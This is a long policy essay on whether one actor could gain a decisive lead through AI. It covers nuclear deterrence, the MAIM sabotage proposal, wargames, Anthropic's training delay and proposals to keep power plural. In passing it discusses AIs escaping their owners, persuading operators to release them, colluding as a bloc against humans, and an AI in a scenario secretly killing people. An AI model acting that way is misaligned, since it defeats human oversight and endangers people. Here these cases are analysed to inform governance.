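*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first essay in a series on how an actor might gain a decisive lead, uses a practical test for such a lead. The actor must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. It must also plausibly be willing to do so, which Bostrom treats as a separate condition. A weapon that would kill almost everyone does not give a democracy a decisive lead, because no democracy would use it.

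The essay also distinguishes capabilities that their owner can reveal from those that work only in secret. A country with a reliable missile shield can announce it and make demands, but a company with a hidden army of drones cannot, because its government would seize the drones. An owner who must keep a weapon secret gains nothing from it without attacking, so secret weapons are likely to do more harm.

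The main routes to dominance make different demands on the leader:

| Route | Factories | Time | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons in large numbers | Many | Enough to test, build and deploy them | Hard to keep once production starts |
| Cyberattack on nuclear forces | Few | Long preparation, then almost instant success | Essential, since a warned rival can repair the weakness |
| Missile defence | Many, to build the interceptors | Enough to finish most of the shield | Hard to keep |
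| Outgrowing every other economy | A large share of the world's industry | Years | Impossible to keep |

After designing a new weapon, a developer must still test it, and may also have to find large amounts of energy and fit the weapon into existing forces. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If so, slow progress in robotics could hold back a country with excellent software.

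Even a country with much better conventional weapons would still face its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish "subnuclear dominance", superiority in conflicts short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly" on power. To move from subnuclear dominance to a strategic monopoly, the leader has to defeat nuclear deterrence. It could prevent the rival's leaders from ordering retaliation, destroy or disable the weapons before launch, or protect its own people from any that get through.

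The leader would need near-perfect reliability because Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule applies. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the leader can stop each one with 99% reliability. If failures are independent, the chance of stopping them all is about 13%. To raise that chance to 99%, the leader would need 99.995% reliability against each warhead. The leader also could not rehearse the attack on the rival's real forces.

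An attack on the system that carries a rival's launch orders might disable every warhead at once. The rival's best protection would be several separately designed systems that do not share a flaw.

AI could still make nuclear forces more vulnerable, for example by helping find submarines and mobile missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that countries may react even if they only have the impression that this has happened. A government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to keep them ready to launch at short notice, which makes an accidental war more likely.

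The economic route avoids confronting nuclear forces at first, but it is the slowest and most visible. A country that used its chips to run millions of AI workers might outgrow the rest of the world, but its rivals would have years to copy it, impose an embargo or attack.

### Whether anyone can get far enough ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader would get far enough ahead to take control. Whether it can dominate a rival may depend on the gap between them. An owner of AI at level 30, for example, might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Reaching a particular level first would then not be enough, though people who favour racing often imagine a level of AI that lets its owner dominate anyone without it.

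Rivals can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would reliably stop a determined attack by a powerful state. In 2025, people generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months. A thief would still need the skill to use and improve the model, and enough computers to run it.

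Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give similar reasons for doubting that superintelligence would bring world domination, and add that countries could probably harden their nuclear forces. A commenter on the essay agreed that the gap between countries matters more than the level either has reached, but pointed out that the gap could widen quickly if AI research sped up. The commenter also described theft as arguably a form of sabotage, because it reduces the leader's advantage.

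The argument that a sufficient lead is hard to get works well if progress is fairly gradual. Its main weakness is the case of an intelligence explosion. There, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely largely on a different point, that the leader would probably lose control of its AI and so would not hold the advantage itself. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't help anyone who wants several independent solutions to survive, because an AI that escaped its owner could also end the competition.

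### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before any of this happens. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid.

Under MAIM, a rival disables an AI project before it can produce a dangerous AI. The name resembles mutual assured destruction, which instead relies on the threat of revenge after an attack. The rival's possible responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.

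*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states could already carry out such threats. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that its competitors would spend on research.

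To make this less dangerous, they want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, agree on inspections, and respond in steps. One trigger they propose is a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help.

Critics doubt that governments would recognise such a project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons:

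- Chips and data centres are easier to count than new algorithms, which may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials.
- A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to confirm it.
- Many laboratories work on advanced AI, often at several sites.
- Spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, so it could itself provoke a crisis.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If American spies miss a real bid for dominance, China might win before anyone responds. If China buys chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for such a bid and attack without cause.

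False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for control, and that spies notice 90% of these bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. When they raise an alarm, the chance that a rival is making a bid is only about 32%. A government that waits for better evidence will attack by mistake less often but miss more real bids.

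Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. For example, everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in many small steps, so it isn't obvious which step should trigger a bombing. Countries can usually tell who launched a missile, while an AI-assisted attack might be hard to trace.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not require revenge or a known attacker, since an anonymous saboteur can disable a project just as well. This answers some of the seven objections. They also say that a threat can work without an exact line, as American threats to answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons seem to do. They add that, in most projections, a fully automated research programme would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. But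 this reply does not help if the breakthrough comes within days, as another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could.

The American nuclear threat also weakens MAIM. If the United States might answer a destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China would take an enormous risk by sabotaging an American project. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might accept the chance of American domination rather than take that risk. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also finds the threat of sabotage unconvincing and proposes mutual restraint instead.

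A threat to destroy a project may not deter a state from starting it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, pointed out that a state that gives up its project voluntarily loses about as much as one that suffers an attack, so it might as well go ahead if there is even a small chance that the attack will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful if it pushed the state towards less dangerous methods or made it spend research money on protection.

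Sabotage may also only delay the leader, who can rebuild data centres or spread the work among smaller ones. If algorithms have driven most recent progress, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says, destroying computers would leave much of the leader's advantage intact. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* states that proposals of this kind require a stage of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and that the interruption must keep anyone from building smarter-than-human systems.

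Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many of these criticisms apply to any race for superintelligence, since frightened governments would spy on and sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is plausible and strengthens their case for agreed rules, but it also means that MAIM's success depends on careful communication between the governments with the most reason to hide what they are doing.

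### When winning the race is a mistake

People who favour racing to build superintelligence believe that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if both beliefs are true, racing is a mistake even for the likely winner.

A leader's nuclear-armed rivals would see its superintelligence project as a threat to their survival. Katzke and Futerman describe three situations in which they might still not attack. They might not understand what superintelligence can do, but then the leader would have no reason to race them. They might not know how far the leader has got, but a project with huge data centres would be very hard to hide. Or they might think they can still win, which would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

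Good security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the leader's work have a stronger reason to use force.

The leader might also lose control of a system that can defeat the world's armies, especially if it developed that system very quickly. If the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign governments, so a democracy that won the race could stop being a democracy.

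Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, but wants to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table compares their payoffs with two sets from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who first present the case for racing and then change the numbers to reflect their objections. Each number is the value to one side, and numbers can be compared only within a row.

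| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Let *q* be the chance that the other side holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This supports their claim that even far from perfect inspections could prevent a race.

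The result depends heavily on the value of racing while the other side holds back. If that value were 9 instead of 2, each side would hold back only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same. Above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice. People who expect the winner to keep control of its AI and avoid a war will therefore reject Katzke and Futerman's conclusion even if they accept the rest of the model.

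Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers still favour racing if a government has any doubt that its rival will hold back. Racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, so racing is no worse than holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. They warn against relying on the exact numbers, and their case rests largely on the arguments that holding back makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be better whenever *q* was above 50%.

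Other researchers use a more pessimistic model. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so they end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive attack makes the situation less stable. Another RAND report offers a neutral model for comparing strategies, in which governments weigh the advantage of being first against risks such as war and uncontrolled AI.

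Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing looks sensible. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers just as bad as losing control. Racing then looks like the smaller risk. If inspections reduced the chance that China would build one to 5%, holding back would be safer.

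Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. By late 2026 that seems doubtful, because Claude Opus 5.5, an ordinary commercial product, chooses AI experiments more efficiently than experts do. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power a project needs.

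### What happened in the games

Nobody has observed a complete race to superintelligence, so researchers have asked people to act one out. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and technology companies trying to build "radically transformative AI". The game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. An independent expert questioned the three senior facilitators about the patterns they had seen. The published summary gives no count of outright victories, but it reports that several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, which the facilitators call "winners take all rather than winner takes all".

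Theft helps to explain this. Stealing models or secret algorithms was one of the most common events in the games, and cyberwarfare was widespread. Companies usually sided with their own governments, which split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc. The losing bloc often used military force to keep the winning bloc from deploying its AI. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress but did not stop it, which somewhat supports the view that sabotage only delays progress.

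Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, but players found it difficult and often deceived each other even after reaching an agreement. Over the years, the facilitators became more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They came to see a guarantee of independence for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical, because it gives the loser less reason to attack.

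RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game scenario called "Two Moonshots", in which participants advise the American president. They first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. No team plays China, so neither side can win.

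Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the lead over China in return for an understanding with it. All the participants had the same scenario, so their disagreement came largely from what they already believed about AI. In another game in the series, "Robot Insurgency", RAND had participants respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

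These games can show which choices people overlook and how a crisis might unfold, but not how likely any outcome is. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* decide how quickly AI improves and what it can do, so a tie between teams may reflect the rules as much as the players' choices. They also built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players may order an attack more readily than real leaders would, since nobody dies, or may fail to imagine how frightened those leaders would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even Americans had trouble switching between playing a president of one party and a president of the other.

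The 43 games are also only one body of evidence, drawn from three people's memories. Katzke and Futerman cite the game to support their claim that a losing state might attack, so the game and their paper are not independent evidence for that claim.

### Competition that depends on a threat

Several independent powers could survive because they keep up with the leader or because nobody can defeat a nuclear deterrent. But in much of this analysis, they survive because they are prepared to attack whichever of them gets too far ahead, and that readiness could itself cause a global catastrophe.

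Suppose the threat of sabotage reduces the chance that one state takes over the world from 30% to 10% but adds a 5% chance of nuclear war. The threat prevents four takeovers for every war it causes, so it is worthwhile only if a war would be less than four times as bad as a takeover. Someone might accept this trade if they think a world dictatorship would last forever, but would not if they expect the leader to be fairly benevolent.

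The risk of war also accumulates over time. If the standoff carries a 2% chance of war each year, the chance is about 10% over five years and 33% over twenty, so MAIM would need to end fairly soon even if it worked. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that it is temporary and hope it will last for some years, until governments can agree on a more stable system.

Governments' beliefs about AI matter as much as what it can do. Import AI quotes a RAND study that found the risk of a preventive attack to be highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the first country to get it will stay ahead. Warning governments about a decisive lead may therefore make war more likely, as Hanson feared in 2008. Without a warning, though, they may fail to notice a real bid for control. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*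 (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AGI gets closer.

Sabotage also preserves less variety than it seems to. It could keep the United States and China independent of each other, but most countries would have no say, because only a few states could credibly threaten sabotage. If governments disabled every project above a certain level of capability, they would also lose any defences that need such advanced AI, and Friedman's many competing solutions would survive only below that level.

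Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, want countries to protect themselves without threatening the leader. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose making AI systems and the industries around them more resilient, and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They take the idea from measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that expects to survive a first strike has less reason to attack early, and its rival has less to gain from attacking it.

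Another RAND paper argues that in some plausible futures, countries or companies that come second in the race could later pull ahead because they are more resilient to accidents and attacks involving AI. This could happen only if the leader left them alone in the meantime or had too small an advantage to stop them.

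## Proposals for keeping several solutions alive

Resilience helps countries that have already fallen behind. Other proposals are meant to keep anyone from getting too far ahead, or to make the leader leave room for everyone else. They can help before anyone has a decisive lead, while a lead is opening, or after someone has one. Helping is hardest after someone has a decisive lead, because the holder can overrule all its rivals combined. Any remaining protection for them must be one that the holder cannot undo or does not want to undo.

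### Secure computers first

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, begins with computer security. They expect knowledge of how to build AGI to spread quickly, so locking up the first one would not protect anybody for long. Everyone else's computers would have to withstand attacks from AGIs that were not locked up.

Engineers have known most of the techniques needed to build secure computer systems since the 1960s and 1970s. In capability-based security, for example, a program can use only the files and devices for which it holds a permission. An attacker who takes over a photo viewer with permission to open one picture gets that picture, but not the owner's email. The best example of a secure system that Peterson and colleagues found is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has a mathematical proof of its security,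 and it survived a test attack that no other software had withstood.

Secure computing could still work while a lead is opening, at least against cyberattacks. Most defences get weaker as the leader pulls ahead, but a program that is provably secure against human hackers should also be secure against a much more capable AI, because a valid proof holds however clever the attacker is.

The proof assumes that the chip works as designed, but a manufacturer or government could have hidden a back door in it. Peterson and colleagues describe a chip that would make such tampering very hard, but it would be at least ten times slower than an ordinary one. They think few people adopt a security feature that reduces performance by even 3%. An AI might also persuade its operators to let it out, though Peterson and colleagues doubt that people are so gullible. And a winner with an army could seize the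 computers.

Replacing the world's software is also slow. Peterson and colleagues want secure systems to grow inside existing ones until people can drop the old parts, much as building codes make owners add earthquake protection when they renovate. They expected few developers to bother until attacks became much worse. Attacks have since become cheaper, as GLM 5.3's $1,000 browser attacks showed. But if AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, most of the world's software will probably still be insecure then.

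### A shield that belongs to nobody

Peterson and colleagues favour Drexler's idea of an "active shield" against nanotechnology. The shield would be a network of machines that detect and stop attacks and watch each other for faults. People would see the information the machines collected only if it met criteria that everyone had agreed on beforehand. The design would be public, and all countries would switch the shield on together.

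Engineers can simulate molecular machines long before they can build them, so countries would have time to agree on a design. But Friedman's organisations use the same time to design weapons. One country might be ready first and attack, or attack only because it feared that another would. Peterson and colleagues write, "We see no simple answer to this challenge." So the plan may fail just as one country starts to gain a lead.

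If the shield succeeded, it would hold what they call "an effective monopoly of force". It would enforce one set of rules on the whole world, which makes it close to a singleton, although no person or country would command it. People could still live and experiment in many different ways under those rules. But they would all depend on one design, so a flaw in it would affect everyone.

### Many AIs instead of one

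Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a sudden rise in AI capability is more likely than a gradual one, and more dangerous. But while Bostrom wants the first superintelligence to have the right goal, Peterson and colleagues argue that developers who can control an AI well enough to give it a good goal can also control it well enough to stop it from taking over. The developers should then let many people use the technology for many different purposes, with no single AI able to dominate. Nobody would have to settle what humanity really wants, which philosophers have disagreed about for thousands of years.

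Peterson and colleagues take the United States Constitution as their model. Its framers were mainly trying to avoid tyranny, not to design an ideal state, so they divided power among institutions that would get in each other's way. The resulting government is slow, but Peterson and colleagues think the loss of speed is worth it.

This argument shows what a careful developer could do, but not that it would want to. Handing out the technology means giving up the lead. A company might do that while it is a few weeks ahead and needs customers, but it would have less reason to if it were about to gain control of the world. The argument also does not apply if the developer cannot control its AI. If the AI is dangerous in careless hands, sharing it makes the weakest-link problem worse.

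The same three people developed the idea in a book, *Gaming the Future*. In *Cooperation with and between AGI’s*, Peter McCluskey (2022) objected that checks and balances work partly because politicians are not very good at colluding, and AIs may be much better at it. They could send each other concepts directly as data, finish a negotiation in seconds and perhaps read each other's code. They might deal fairly with one another but act as a single bloc toward humans. McCluskey compares humans in that position to cats, which are good at getting humans to feed them but have no say when humans agree to have them neutered.

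McCluskey also considered making many AIs whose values approximate human ones, each with its own random mistakes. If the mistakes were independent and the AIs had equal power, the mistakes would tend to cancel out. For example, if each AI's values were typically off by 10 units, the average of 100 such AIs would typically be off by 1. But if a shared training method caused a common error of 6 units, the average would still be off by about 6, however many AIs there were. McCluskey thinks it "wildly optimistic" to expect mostly independent mistakes.

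McCluskey finds Drexler's methods for preventing collusion between AIs more promising. A developer can have several different AIs propose answers and others criticise them, give each one only the information it needs, and reset their memories between tasks. One company can do this inside its own laboratory, so the methods could still work if that company were far ahead. They are affordable, but McCluskey fears that most developers will skip them unless people worry much more about collusion. He gives a 50% chance that Drexler's ideas will provide enough time to find something more stable with superintelligent advice.

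### Defences that need no central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, which protect them without putting anybody in charge. He set out this programme, called "d/acc" (the *d* stands for "defensive" and "decentralised", among other things), in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*.

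In 2025 Buterin applied the idea to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a race to superintelligence. In one of its endings, an AI secretly infects nearly everyone with engineered germs and then kills them. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* objected that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences hardly improve. It argued that a world with medicine as advanced as the scenario's should also be able to filter its air, detect new germs quickly and treat people who catch them.

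This is a fair correction to arguments that compare a future attacker with present-day defenders. Partial defences can also combine to stop an epidemic, whereas a missile shield has to stop almost every warhead. Suppose each infected person would normally infect six others. If clean air prevents 60% of those infections, each person still infects 2.4 others and the disease keeps spreading. If a vaccine then prevents 60% of the remaining infections, each person infects 0.96 others and the outbreak dies out.

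Buterin's approach also partly answers Turchin's objection that decentralised monitoring cannot deal with people who work in secret, because an air filter removes a germ whether or not anyone has found the laboratory that made it.

But somebody has to install the filters beforehand. If a leader's AI improves greatly within a few weeks, its rivals may be able to design much better defences in that time, but will not be able to refit millions of buildings. The attacker can also test several germs against the defences, or choose something other than a germ. Defences already in place would keep working after one actor gained a decisive lead, and would save lives if that actor used disease as a weapon, but they would not restore anyone's power to compete with it.

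### What happens when the leader slows down

A leader can also keep rivals in the race by slowing down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

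Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Dewi Gould and J Bostock used the project's model for a similar calculation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). The table gives both sets of results.

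| Measure | What it postpones | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
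| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement does not confirm them. Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

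The training delay has such a small effect because research continues. Anthropic's staff still have their existing models and computers, and can use the six weeks to find better methods for the January run. A waiting period affects research more directly, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse.

Waiting periods would matter more if AI began to improve very quickly. Ord showed that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, progress cannot become infinite by a fixed date. If each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 rounds a year, and a 60-day wait would allow at most six. Work using older models could still speed up between rounds, so a wait would limit the fastest kind of progress without stopping the rest.

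Critics wanted much longer waits. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock point out that none of these waits would provide that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. Even if six more generations of models separated today's AI from a dangerous one, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days.

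The training delay does somewhat better at keeping rivals in the race. If the other companies carry on, Anthropic's next model could come out six weeks later relative to theirs, whereas Fable 5.2 led the field for only about a week. But if the delay holds back Anthropic's research by only two or three days, its private research lead will hardly shrink, and the race will look closer to outsiders than it is.

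They also cannot easily check that the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished a training run and would have used its computers for other work anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a deception. Amodei has proposed a better check, in which independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

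### Why a company will not stop alone

A leader that slows down alone may lose its place to someone less careful. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down.

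Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the pressure with invented numbers. Suppose a careful company thinks the chance of things going well is 80% if it moves quickly, 60% if it stops and a rival gets there first, and 95% if everybody stops. By its own estimate, stopping alone would make the world less safe, so it should stop only if it thinks there is more than a 57% chance that the others will follow. But every company can tell itself that it is the careful one, so all of them may keep going.

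Because of spillover, stopping would reduce a leader's advantage less than this suggests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. In Gan's model, 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from the leader. A leader that slows down therefore loses less of its lead than it would against rivals who did all their own research.

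Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland argues that safety will take many years of work, far longer than the American lead. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) would delay superintelligence until 2040.

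An international slowdown would do more for pluralism than a company's six-week delay, because it could prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead while it lasted. But it would need inspectors with access to every large data centre and governments willing to act on their findings. The longer the slowdown lasts and the cheaper AI becomes, the more power those inspectors will need, so a plan to prevent one actor from controlling AI could end up giving that control to the inspectors.

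### Sharing safety methods and keeping the rest

A leading AI developer can also share its safety methods without revealing what makes its AI powerful. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its practices attract employees. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

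This is useful if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, since it may improve the least careful developers. It does less for diversity, because if every company adopts the leader's methods, they will all have the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai found this problem in the methods that take few resources to adopt.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set a good example from second place. Anthropic's approach encourages its rivals to be safer but also to reach superintelligence sooner. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, and if that is right, the gain in safety is too small to justify reaching superintelligence sooner. Sharing safety methods would also not prevent a decisive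 lead, because the leader would not have to share anything else.

### Promises made before anyone has won

Some proposals would set in advance what a winner would owe everyone else, in case there is only one. Peterson and colleagues revive Drexler's idea of an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of all unowned resources in space. They expect AGI to make human labour almost worthless and capital extremely productive, so people without capital would have nothing to trade. People would get some of their share at once and the rest gradually through a trust, because nobody has experience of managing such property.

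If the sun's output alone were divided equally among 8 billion people, each person's share would be about 2,400 times as much energy as the whole world now uses. Different groups could use their shares to build very different societies. A fair division would also make losing the race less frightening. Hanson hoped that rival projects would achieve a similar effect by buying shares in each other.

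A title to part of the sun's output is valuable only if somebody enforces it. Before anyone has a decisive lead, the competitors might all agree to the division because none knows who will win. Once one has won, the others can no longer make the winner comply. Drexler relied on active shields to protect people's shares from theft, so Inheritance Day depends on the earlier plan for a shield.

Every promise by a future winner has this problem. Suppose keeping a promise to share power is worth 60 to the winner, breaking it is worth 100, and being punished for breaking it would subtract 200. The winner will keep the promise if it expects more than a 20% chance of punishment. A decisive lead reduces that chance to roughly zero. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post similarly expected Anthropic to keep its safety promises until perhaps the last few months before superintelligence, because breaking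 them earlier would lose it people's trust for very little gain.

States already have this difficulty with each other. Courts enforce contracts between businesses, but Guive Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that nobody can extract a binding promise from a sovereign state. New technology might help with some obstacles to agreement. For example, cryptography could let a country prove a fact about its weapons without revealing how they work, and reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader is sincere. But a leader who is sincere today could still break the agreement after winning.

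Joint control would avoid the need for trust because no party could act alone. In early 2025, Buterin suggested a way to slow AI down in an emergency. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies each signed a new permission every week. The same signatures would cover all the chips, so nobody could switch off a rival's and keep their own running.

Buterin's brake could work while one party is pulling ahead, because it would stop the leader and the followers at the same time. But any one body could halt the world's AI by refusing to sign. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is about 14%. A government with its own chip factories could also secretly make chips without the lock, so the brake needs inspections too. It would stop working once any party no longer needed the locked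 chips.

A winner might instead build the promise into the AIs that enforce its rules. Assadi explains that AGIs would not have to age or die, could preserve detailed instructions indefinitely, and might return to an earlier version of themselves if their goals began to drift. If these AIs refused to help the winner break the promise, it could hold even after a decisive lead. But a winner who could retrain the AIs could remove the promise, and if nobody could retrain them, any mistake in the original instructions would be permanent.

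*All Watched Over*, a 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues for spreading power while people still can. Its author, who works on AI safety, accepts that ever larger systems could concentrate power in a few hands. The essay holds that no company, government or AI should be in charge, even a well-meaning one, and that developers must build this into AI from the start. Revolutions that concentrate power in order to free people often end in authoritarian rule, and a winner that intends to create a decentralised world may never do so. The enforcement problem supports this view. But the essay does not describe a mechanism for spreading power, and the high cost of frontier AI makes one hard to design.

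### Where competition may lead

Keeping several competitors alive could also end badly. Assadi worries about what he calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers won the fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen it.

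Something similar could happen to AIs. If they can copy and modify themselves, the ones that work hardest or reproduce fastest may replace the rest. Their goals could drift far from those of the people who made them. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious because consciousness does not help them compete. This could happen even if all the developers made their AIs carefully.

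Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give their users an advantage. Independent states could agree to avoid them, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Or defence could become so strong that each community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met when the earlier ones are not, there is a 12.5% chance that none will be met. If each chance is 20%, the figure is 51%. Assadi argues that dismissing the danger takes great confidence in at least one of the three conditions, but does not endorse any particular numbers.

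This is a serious argument for a good singleton, which could stop a ruinous competition without persuading every competitor. Turchin goes further and calls a global control system run by a superintelligence the most stable long-term protection, because it could foresee catastrophes far in advance. He thinks nearly all successful prevention efforts will end in some kind of worldwide AI surveillance. A distributed network of AIs could run that system instead of a single AI, so even his preferred outcome leaves some room for decentralisation.

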